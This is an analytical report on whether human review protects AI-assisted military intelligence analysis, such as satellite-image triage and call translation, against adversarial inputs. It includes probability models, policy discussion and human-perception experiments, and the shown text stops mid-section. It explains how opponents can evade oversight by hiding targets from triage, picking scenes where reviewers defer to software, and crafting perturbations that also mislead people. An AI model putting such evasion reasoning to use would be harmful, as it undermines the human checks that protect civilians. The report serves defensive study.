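# Human analyst review as a safeguard against adversarially induced errors in AI-assisted intelligence analysis

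## How analysts and AI share the work, and what an adversary can change

In AI-assisted intelligence work, software searches satellite images, drone video, and intercepted calls and messages for things that matter, and a human analyst confirms or corrects what it finds before anyone relies on it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies describe this review as a safeguard. It seems fair to expect it to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is much less obvious that it works when an opponent has deliberately caused the software's mistake by altering what a camera or microphone picks up.

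Agencies use AI because they collect more data than their staff can look at. In DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, John Urby, a former US Army intelligence analyst now at the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology, says analysts could not get through every piece of data and decide what is valid without AI. His employer paid for the article, so it is better evidence of how the industry describes the job than of how well the tools do it. Urby expects many analysts to spend less time gathering data and more time validating it, which would make review a larger part of the work. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, only some of which concern intelligence. That count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which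 audits for Congress.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known of these tools, and the running example here, is the US military's Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. According to GAO, Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, does much more than identify objects. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and that it condenses hours or days of work into minutes. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate fuel and munitions. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks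 or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. They add that US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. If a hundredth of the staff handles the same work, each person is responsible for roughly a hundred times as much of it and may have less time to examine any one item closely.

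### From collection to approval

Agencies publish little about how material moves from a sensor to a decision, and almost nothing about how they process intercepted calls. The two accounts below are simplified composites, and the one about a phone call is based on what call-processing software generally does rather than on an official description.

A satellite photograph of a military base is an example of raw input, meaning the original image, recording or message rather than the AI's label, transcript, translation or summary of it. The photograph arrives with thousands of others, and software processes them first. It tags each image with a place and a time, searches it for objects such as tanks or aircraft, and draws a labelled box around each one it detects, often with a confidence score. DefenseScoop reports that AI has done this kind of tagging in the war in Ukraine. The results determine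 which images go to the top of an analyst's queue. This automatic sorting, called triage, decides which material an analyst sees at all. No person looks at the images during this step, and a photograph in which the software detects nothing of interest may never be opened.

An analyst now opens an image from the top of the queue. She sees the photograph with the AI's boxes drawn over it, so she can compare the raw input with the AI's output. She can zoom in, call up older pictures of the same spot, and delete a label that is plainly wrong. She then writes a report, and the colleagues who read it usually don't see the photograph. They get a sentence, such as "two air-defence vehicles, north gate", or a symbol on a map, and have to retrieve the photograph to check it.

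The phone call is handled differently from the image. A receiver picks up two men speaking a language that few of the agency's analysts know. Software may identify the language, match the numbers or voices against a list, transcribe the speech, translate the transcript and summarize it in a few lines. Triage uses the numbers, the voices and the text. The analyst who gets the call reads an English translation, or only the summary. The recording may be one click away, but it is of little use to someone who does not speak the language, and a real check requires a linguist with time to listen. The person reviewing the image normally sees the raw input and can check it at a glance, while the person reviewing the call normally sees only the AI's output, which can take a scarce specialist an hour to check.

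Suppose both items point to the same building and someone proposes it as a target. The next step is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current before a strike. For targets that the US military picks well in advance, Albergotti describes a list that Central Command has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. He says people check the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Some of his sources are anonymous, and others are former officials describing common practice. Vetters may pull fresh photographs or work from a database entry that summarises an old one. At this stage, too, they rely on software to settle doubts. If they notice something odd, they would normally pass the target on to computer vision software, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes.

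In the last step, approval, a commander takes legal advice and weighs a summary of the target, its location, the proposed weapon and the expected harm to civilians. This is the most senior human judgement in the chain and typically the furthest from the raw input. If the commander asks whether a building is really a headquarters, the answer will usually be the one the earlier steps produced.

Each of these people is a backstop, a later check that others rely on to catch errors an earlier stage let through. In the chain described, the analyst receives only what the triage software forwards, and the vetter and the commander receive mostly what the analyst wrote, so they all see less than the word "backstop" suggests.

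### What an adversary can change

An adversarial input is an image, recording, text or physical object that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI system misreads it. Models that recognise objects or speech rely on statistical patterns learned from their training data, and some of those patterns mean nothing to a person. An opponent who disturbs them can change the model's output while a person still sees an obvious tank in the picture or hears an ordinary call on a bad line. The opponent can alter the file, or the object itself before the satellite passes over. An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, can privately test alterations on an exact copy as often as they like.

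The wrong output that follows is an adversarially induced error, which is an error that an opponent caused on purpose. It can take three forms. If the alteration hides something, the AI fails to report it, which is a miss. If the alteration invents something, the AI reports a thing that is not there, which is a false alarm. In the third form, the AI mislabels a real object or misinterprets a real sentence.

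| Effect | In the satellite image | In the phone call | What reaches the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The model draws no box around a missile launcher | The transcript lacks the sentence that names a meeting place | Nothing, or an item with no flag on it |
| Inventing | The model marks a launcher in an empty field | The transcript contains an order that nobody gave | A flagged item with nothing behind it |
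| Changing a label or meaning | The model labels a launcher as a fuel truck | The translation turns "we are leaving" into "we are attacking" | A wrong description, provided it still looks worth an analyst's time |

An adversary who makes the triage software report a launcher that isn't there must also fool the analyst who examines the flagged image of an empty field. Hiding a real launcher only requires fooling the software, because an unflagged image may never reach an analyst. An adversary who wants to avoid human review will therefore prefer to hide objects or have the software label them as something unimportant.

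To an analyst, ordinary errors look similar to those an opponent causes, but the two need to be distinguished. An ordinary error happens because the light was poor, the vehicle was a rare type or the phone line was bad. These errors tend to recur in recognisable conditions, and experienced analysts may learn where the software is weak. But an opponent picks the place and the moment, and can pick the kind of error that reviewers are least likely to notice.

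Stale data causes a different kind of error. The AI or the analyst may have read the image correctly, but the scene has changed since it was taken. Albergotti's sources say the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was an error of this kind. Such errors can kill people without any adversarial attack, and a reviewer who carefully re-examines the old image will only confirm the outdated reading.

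Traditional camouflage fools the analyst as well as the model. A net over a gun hides it from both, and a good inflatable tank looks like a tank to both, so the analyst has no advantage over the model. By contrast, the adversarial inputs that interest most researchers fool the model, but a person with the raw input could still get them right. Real deceptions can use both methods, and an opponent who expects human review has good reason to combine them.

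These causes are hard to tell apart afterward because a wrong label looks the same whatever produced it. The definition of "AI incident response" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) distinguishes technical malfunctions from adversarial attacks and covers both. Finding out which has occurred requires someone to keep the raw input and examine it, and an agency that finds an attack may not want the attacker to know. This is partly why public evidence about real operations contains almost no confirmed adversarial attacks on AI systems.

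### The case for the person in the chain

The strongest version of the claim under test is that people see what machines misread, so a person in the process limits the damage. This is plausible because human sight and hearing work differently from a model, so an alteration tuned to a model may have no effect on an analyst. Analysts also know things that the image doesn't show. An analyst who knows that a valley has no railway will not accept a locomotive there, however high the model's confidence score. Review can also be useful without being perfect. Deceiving both a model and a person is harder than deceiving the model alone, and a reviewer who catches even half of the false targets spares half of the people who would have been struck.

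Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that software compares pixels with learned patterns, whereas soldiers infer intent and weigh context, especially where an enemy hides among civilians. He is arguing against weapons that fire without human authorisation, so he defends human judgement over the use of force more than human review of software output. He also describes a mistake of his own from August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved and Ramos mentions no deception. He made the error despite his training and judgement, and with several sources in agreement. He thinks a system that could flag contradictions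 between sensors might have changed the outcome, which supports combining human judgement with some checking by machine.

The claim also depends on the reviewer being willing to overrule the software at the right times. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Following earlier research, Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by approving the launcher in the empty field. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst passes over an unboxed launcher in plain view. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct machine advice. One example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' account,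 the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A reviewer who distrusted everything would catch every adversarial input but also reject the software's correct outputs.

Researchers can measure how well review works with the conditional catch rate, the share of AI errors that a reviewer corrects among the cases the reviewer examined. This rate excludes errors in cases that triage never forwarded. A reviewer may therefore score very well even if an adversary's most effective deceptions never reach them, so an assessment of review has to cover the whole chain, including triage.

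### What official policy asks of the person

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The directive treats deception mainly as an engineering problem. Weapons that use AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and testing must include realistic countermeasures by an adaptive enemy. Two of the directive's definitions, taken together, also make the operator a backstop against deception. An operator-supervised weapon is one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage, including when it fails, and the listed causes of failure include spoofing and decoys. Training must cover the limits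 of a system's autonomy, including those caused by enemy action, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit data sources. The directive does not require anyone to look at the raw input before approving a strike.

A larger gap lies earlier in the process, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. A stand-alone tool that sorts imagery or translates calls therefore appears to fall outside it, even if the tool's errors could lead to a strike. The boundary is unclear, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, much of what Maven does would come under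 the rules for weapons.

On 5 June 2026 the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and called for a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would address the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the existing directive keeps weapons "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in late July. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version,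 but it may no longer be in force.

The main international statement is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It is not legally binding. Under the provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons included similar wording in a May 2025 draft. Governments that rely on people to check AI therefore also acknowledge in writing that those people may defer to it too much.

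The training and oversight may not exist in practice. GAO found in October 2026 that the Pentagon office responsible for AI faced workforce problems in implementing the department's principles for responsible AI, and recommended that it act on them. Officials also acknowledge that the department's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

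## When a second look can catch an error

The conditional catch rate covers only the errors that a reviewer examines. Multiplying it by the chance that an error reaches her gives the overall chance that the error will be caught.

### The chance that an error survives

Take a single item, such as a satellite image. A wrong output gets through if the AI makes an error on that item and the review fails to remove it. The review removes it only if a person looks at the item and, having looked, corrects it. The chance that someone looks, given that the AI is wrong, is P(reviewed | AI error), where the vertical bar means "given". The chance that this person then corrects the error is P(caught | AI error and reviewed), which is the conditional catch rate. Both things have to happen, so the two probabilities multiply, and the error survives in all the remaining cases:

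P(error survives) = P(AI error) × [1 − P(reviewed | AI error) × P(caught | AI error and reviewed)]

Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items, people look at half of its errors, and they correct 80% of the errors they look at. Review then removes 40% of the errors, and 0.6% of all items still have a wrong output. Perfect reviewers would only bring that down to 0.5%, because they would never see half of the errors.

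The formula does not include the reviewer's average accuracy. That average mostly reflects how she does on items the AI got right, which are the great majority. If the AI errs on 40 of 10,000 images, a reviewer who accepts every output without looking is right 99.6% of the time but catches none of the 40 errors.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined the same problem in breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. Their numerical example uses made-up but realistic figures. The specialist misses about 19% of cancers overall, but the figures imply that she misses 46% of those the software missed. Using her average in the formula would therefore suggest that she catches 81% of the software's misses, when she would catch 54%.

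An agency that tracks only overall accuracy could conclude that review has improved even when reviewers have become worse at catching the AI's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One form of AI assistance split each question into parts and suggested answers to many of them. Three-person panels had an accuracy of 64.5% with this assistance and 62.5% without it. On the questions that the AI model got wrong, however, accuracy was 21.8% with assistance and 36.2% without. The comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference, and nobody was attacking the AI.

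### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Software searches 10,000 image tiles, which are small squares cut from satellite photographs, and 100 of the tiles show a missile launcher. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software makes mistakes only when someone attacks it, so it normally flags exactly those 100 tiles. Analysts see only the tiles it flags.

An opponent now hides 40 of the 100 launchers from the software. The software correctly flags the other 60, and the analysts confirm all of them. The analysts never review the 40 launchers the software missed, so P(reviewed | AI error) is zero and all 40 errors remain. Better training, more time or a second analyst would make no difference.

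Suppose the opponent instead makes the software report 40 launchers in empty tiles. The software flags 140 tiles and the analysts look at every one, so they have a chance to correct each of the 40 errors. If they reject 90% of the false alarms, 4 remain. If they reject 80%, 8 remain, so a seemingly modest drop in skill doubles the number of false targets.

### Correcting errors and discovering an attack

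Showing analysts a small random sample of the tiles that the software did not flag does almost nothing to correct errors from hidden launchers. Suppose analysts open a random 2% of these tiles, about 199, and spot 80% of the launchers in them. Each hidden launcher then has a 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% chance of being found. If there are 40 hidden launchers, analysts find 0.64 on average and miss more than 39.

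As a way of discovering that something is wrong, it does much better. Each launcher escapes with probability 0.984, and all 40 escape with probability 0.984 to the power of 40, which is about 52%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.8)^40 ≈ 48%

If the opponent repeats the attack on five daily batches, the chance that analysts find at least one hidden launcher rises to about 96%, even though they would find only about 3 of the 200. One confirmed find can be far more useful than the location of a single launcher, because the agency can then search the unflagged tiles again or stop relying on the software in that region.

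Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning, since they cannot measure every container in a plant. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, split the chance of detection into a selection probability (inspectors pick a container with material missing) and an identification probability (their measurement reveals the loss). In the example above, these are the 2% and the 80%. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates the chance of detection for a range of schemes, from a few large thefts to many small ones, and reports the lowest figure. In their calculation, which used synthetic data for a uranium enrichment plant, the thief's best plan was to take material from two of three stocks, which left inspectors an 11%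 chance of detecting the theft.

By that standard, the 48% overstates the protection, because the opponent decides how many launchers to hide. The same check has an 8% chance of finding at least one of five hidden launchers and a 1.6% chance of finding a single one, so it is a poor defence against one well-placed launcher. Random checks are a reasonable defence against widespread hiding, but even with 40 hidden launchers, analysts would have to open about 9% of the unflagged tiles, or roughly 900 per batch, to have a 95% chance of finding any.

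Real software also misses launchers when nobody is attacking it. If it ordinarily missed ten per batch, the 2% check would find at least one of them in about 15% of batches. A missed launcher becomes evidence of an attack only after someone compares the finding with the usual miss rate or examines the raw input for tampering.

### How an alert changes what a reviewer accepts

The example treats the analysts' 90% and 80% rates as fixed, but a person's catch rate depends on what she expects to see. This is explained by signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines decide whether a faint signal is present. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applies the theory to operators on flight decks and in control rooms who receive alerts from an automated monitor.

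The theory uses two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the analyst can tell a launcher from an empty field. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average strength of evidence in tiles with launchers and in tiles without. At a d′ of zero she cannot tell them apart. The decision threshold is how much evidence she requires before she reports a launcher. With a lower threshold she finds more launchers but also reports more launchers in empty tiles.

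Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for the best threshold. It takes the form of a ratio, β, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be if a launcher is present than if the tile is empty. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the formula reduces to the odds against a launcher before she looks:

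β = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability that the tile holds a launcher. For a tile picked at random from the 10,000, p is 1% and β is 99, so she should demand strong evidence of a launcher. If the software has flagged the tile and its flags are normally right 95% of the time, β drops to about 0.05. She should then conclude that the tile holds a launcher even if the picture alone looks somewhat more like an empty field.

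Setting the threshold for accepting an alert by the software's usual reliability is a sensible way to handle ordinary errors, and it involves no automation bias. It works less well when an opponent invents launchers. Suppose an analyst with a sensitivity of 3 always uses the best threshold for normal conditions, and the evidence follows the standard bell curves. If the software's alerts are normally right 80% of the time, she rejects 85% of invented launchers, so 6 out of 40 get through. If the alerts are normally right 95% of the time, she rejects 70% and 12 get through. At 99%, she rejects about half and about 20 get through. Her sensitivity is the same in all three cases, but the more reliable the software normally is, the easier it is to get a false alarm past a rational reviewer.

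Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, found a related pattern, which they call a "dominance trap," across seven clinical case studies. An AI that is much more accurate than the clinician can erode the corrections the clinician would otherwise make.

A warning about the attack would help the analyst considerably. Suppose the software normally raises 105 alerts, 100 of them real, and the attack adds 40 false ones. If she knew this, her best threshold would rise and she would reject 89% of the invented launchers, leaving about 4 instead of 12, but she would also reject about 4 of the 100 real launchers instead of perhaps 1. This is another reason discovering an attack is worth more than correcting one error. However, she may never get a warning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists detecting that a model is under attack as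 an ongoing challenge, and cites a result that spotting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

When the software raises no alert, the analyst's threshold for reporting a launcher rises. If one unflagged tile in 1,000 normally holds a launcher, β is 999, and the same analyst spots only 21% of launchers, even before accounting for any tendency to overlook rare targets. To reach the 80% assumed for the random check, she must accept weaker evidence, and she will then report launchers in about 1.5% of empty tiles. In a sample of 199 tiles, that produces an average of about three false reports and 0.64 real finds. Someone has to check each report against older photographs or another sensor before it counts as a discovery.

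Changing the threshold for flagging an error cannot make up for missing evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, stresses that overseers need cues they can access and notice in time. A fluent English summary of an intercepted call may contain no cue that the translation is wrong. The analyst's sensitivity to that error is then close to zero, and she can only decide how much to trust such summaries as a group.

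### Why a tested error rate does not predict performance under attack

An agency can test its software and its analysts on sample images and measure how often each is wrong. Those error rates apply to images like the ones in the sample. An opponent picks images deliberately, so the rates may be a very poor guide to how often the software and analysts will be wrong about those images.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) cites the extreme case of an artificial dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one test item in 100 million. At the time, nobody had shown the same for photographs. However, an attacker may only need to try ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argues that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, highly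 repeatable and shared between models. Repeatability is probably the most worrying for an intelligence agency. An opponent who discovers one paint pattern that makes the software overlook a launcher can put it on every launcher, and a 1% error rate in testing could suddenly become 60% or 90% in use.

According to NIST, AI systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack. An agency that cuts back on human review because its software now scores higher for accuracy may therefore be cutting it where an opponent has the most to gain.

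The reviewer's catch rate has the same weakness. In Strigini and colleagues' example, a tenfold cut in the software's failures on easy X-rays lowered the share of cancers missed in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult X-rays, which made up only a tenth of cases, lowered it to 17.1%, because the specialist depended most on the software for those. An opponent can look for scenes where the software fails and the analyst relies on it heavily. For example, analysts who reject 90% of invented launchers on average might reject nearly all in open desert but only half in a scrapyard, so the opponent would choose the scrapyard.

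Opponents may have no copy of the model and only a rough idea of how analysts work. A test team that tries to deceive the software and the analysts together, as a real adversary would, gives a much better estimate of how well review works than a random sample does. NIST recommends this kind of adversarial testing for new defences, but notes that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck will find.

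### Less time for each item

Analyst time affects both review terms in the survival formula, though it is not itself a term. Ten analysts working six hours each have 3,600 minutes, which allows about 26 minutes per tile for 140 flagged tiles but only 15 seconds per tile for 14,000. If the analysts still spend 26 minutes on each tile, they reach only 1% of the larger set, and P(reviewed | AI error) falls sharply. Opening every tile lowers the conditional catch rate instead.

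When viewing time is cut, the share of errors an analyst catches may fall even faster. If every moment of looking added independent evidence, sensitivity would grow with the square root of viewing time, so cutting the time to a quarter would halve sensitivity. This idealisation gives a rough sense of the scale. The analyst with a sensitivity of 3, working with alerts that are normally right 95% of the time, rejected 70% of invented launchers. At a sensitivity of 1.5 she rejects only 11%, and about 35 of the 40 get past her. She has so little evidence of her own that following the alert is usually her best choice.

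AI need not leave analysts with less time. Without the software, the same ten people would have had 22 seconds for each of the 10,000 tiles. If triage picks out 100 tiles, they have 36 minutes for each. The effect on review depends on whether the agency uses the time saved to review images more closely, search more territory or employ fewer people. Maven's reported staffing suggests fewer people, although those figures cover a whole targeting cell, not just image review. An opponent can also add to the workload by creating many false targets, but a sudden jump in alerts might reveal the attack.

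### Are human and machine errors independent?

The case for human review often rests, openly or not, on multiplying two error rates. If the software and the analyst each miss 10% of deceptions, only 1% should get past both. This holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that the analyst is no more likely to miss a deception when the software has missed it. Independence in turn depends on several premises, some sounder than others.

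Human review can catch a model's errors partly because people and models find different things difficult. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is zero when two observers are right and wrong on the same items no more often than chance would produce, and one when they agree perfectly. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. On a different visual task, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average of 0.489 for pairs of people. Shi and colleagues, using another measure of correlation, found 0.41 between people and an AI model and 0.60 between two AI models. People therefore add something that a second model would not, but their ordinary errors overlap with the machine's well beyond chance. The overlap is also hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried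 prompting language models to make forecasting errors unlike people's, and the correlation turned negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task.

A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Strigini and colleagues write the chance that both software and reader miss a feature as the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. In an invented example, half of the images are clear and half are foggy, and software and analyst each miss 2% of launchers in the clear images and 38% in the foggy ones. Each misses 20% on average, so if their misses were independent, 4% of launchers would be missed by both, but in this example 7.2% are. If the analyst were instead weak on clear images and strong on foggy ones, with the same 20% average, only 0.8% would be missed by both.

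A human reviewer may catch errors caused by deliberate alterations more easily than errors caused by fog. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written software, cites evidence that alterations that reliably fool models measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. If an opponent alters a sharp photograph of a launcher, an analyst who opens it should therefore find the error easier to catch than most of the AI's ordinary mistakes. The premise that a second look can catch the error is fairly strong for this kind of attack.

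Independence also requires the analyst to make up her mind before she sees the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that the assumption is idealised and that many real deployments may not meet it. It fails, for example, when an analyst opens a photograph on which the AI has already drawn its boxes. Strigini and colleagues contrast reading an X-ray before seeing the software's marks with reading the two together, which is faster but may bias the reader. Research on attacks has mostly ignored this influence. According to *Position* (2025), the few adversarial studies that include people tend to test the person and the model separately, so they do not show how one influences the other. Experiments are needed to measure how often people follow wrong advice, but any tendency to do so makes their errors less independent of the AI's.

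The analyst also needs evidence of her own, and someone who reads only a translated call has none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who double-counts the information she shares with an AI because she treats its advice as independent when it partly rests on that information. A commander who sees an AI detection, an analyst's report and a symbol on a map, all derived from one photograph, could easily make this mistake.

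The weakest premise in the case for human review is that the opponent tries to fool only the machine. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* considers an attacker trying to get past a checkpoint with both face recognition and a human guard. This attacker would prefer a prosthetic disguise that fools both to glasses that fool only the software. Anyone who knows that analysts review the flagged images would likewise prefer a method that fools both the software and the analysts.

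Engineers in nuclear safety have long had a rough way to allow for such dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a standard method that raises the chance of a second failure once a first has occurred:

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the chance of the second failure if the two were independent, and a is the degree of dependence. The method covers successive human actions, so applying it to software followed by an analyst is only an analogy. For an analyst who would independently accept 10% of the 40 invented launchers, it gives these results:

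| Dependence | Degree (a) | Invented launchers that survive, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 4 |
| Low | 5% | 6 |
| Moderate | 14% | 9 |
| High | 50% | 22 |
| Complete | 100% | 40 |

Yang and Park point out that the levels have no documented technical basis. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator ranged from 20% to 100%, with no more than 16 trials per pair. No comparable estimate seems to exist for analysts who review the output of an AI system under attack.

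Review can be useful without full independence. Even at high dependence, the analyst in the table rejects 18 of the 40 invented launchers. Campagner and colleagues find that a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone despite some automation bias, if their errors remain different enough. In Shi and colleagues' data, panels without AI assistance correctly answered about 37% of the questions that one of the models got wrong. That is useful, but far below the 90% an agency might assume if it multiplied the two error rates.

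## Experiments with adversarial inputs shown to people

Researchers can test whether an adversarial input also fools people by altering a picture or recording so that a model gets it wrong, then asking people what they see or hear. They seldom do this. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, *Position* counts only nine that deal meaningfully with people. The count probably misses small listening tests in the appendices of attack papers, because it relies on keywords and a similarity score for each abstract, followed by a manual check.

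Most of the experiments test whether alterations designed to fool a model also mislead people, and a smaller group tests whether people can tell when an AI is wrong. Participants were mostly volunteers or paid online workers looking at everyday pictures, and none of the picture experiments below used satellite photographs or trained image analysts. The image models predate 2025, and current models may fail on different pictures. The findings about people should stay valid longer than those about the software because human eyesight has not changed.

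### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns followed each picture to cut short further visual processing. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures carried a pattern computed to make ten image-recognition models of the time mistake a cat for a dog or vice versa. The pattern changed the brightness of pixels by up to 32 steps on a scale of about 256, which is enough for a person to notice. For comparison, other pictures carried the same kind of pattern upside down, which degrades a picture about as much but changed the answers of two test models on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

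People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same design and group sizes, and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The altered pictures fooled the two test models, which were not used to compute the patterns, 57% to 89% of the time. People were far harder to fool, even when they saw the pictures for only a sixteenth of a second.

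The experiment also included pictures for which neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to a classifier, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the animal the pattern targeted more often than chance, so the pattern did more than degrade the image. The bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that people without a time limit generally still see the true object, but their evidence for this is informal. They invite readers to look at the pictures themselves, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture, a spider that participants often mistook for a snake.

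### Pictures with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested longer viewing in three online experiments, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat. The alterations changed pixels by 2 to 16 steps, much less than in the earlier work.

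In all three experiments, people's choices matched the models' slightly more often than chance. The bias was about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. With the faintest alteration, participants in the omelette experiment chose the copy the models would have chosen 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to make the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. Alterations aimed at models can therefore influence people who are not rushed, but only slightly.

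A 52% preference is a long way from a false identification. People would score 52% if the alteration decided one choice in 25 and they tossed a coin for the other 24. The real object also gave them no guidance, since both copies showed the same omelette and nobody had to believe that a cat was present. Signal detection theory gives a way to express the size of the effect. For a choice between two pictures, sensitivity is:

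d′ = √2 × z(share of choices)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. The participants' 52% gives a d′ of about 0.07, and the network's 85.3% gives about 1.5. The analyst in the earlier example, with a d′ of 3 and alerts that were normally right 95% of the time, accepted 12 of 40 invented launchers. If the alteration also shifted her own evidence by 0.07, she would accept about 13. A preference of 56%, typical of the two experiments with the larger bias, would raise that to about 15. Applying results from images of omelettes to images of launchers is imprecise, but it suggests that her justified trust in the alert causes far more of her errors than the altered pixels' effect on her own perception.

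People also did well when they only had to name what a single altered picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues report relatively few errors, even with alterations of 16 steps. At 32 steps and with no time limit, 50 people choosing between "cat" and "dog" were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% with the flipped pattern. The difference may partly be due to such a heavy pattern hiding parts of the animal.

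Averages like these may understate the risk for pictures that are already ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and after alteration the resemblance is obvious even on long viewing. They did not use this picture in the experiment, and they say that typical pictures did not fool people who had time to look. But a vehicle in a satellite image may be only a few dozen pixels across, and an analyst may be unsure whether it is a launcher or a fuel truck. A small alteration could matter more in such scenes, and an opponent can choose them.

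### Alterations that change what people see

The reassuring results come from alterations tuned to ordinary models. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also used hardened models, whose training had included adversarial pictures to make them resistant to such alterations. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations made with an ordinary model hardly affected their answers, but alterations of the same overall size made with a hardened model changed about 90% of them. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

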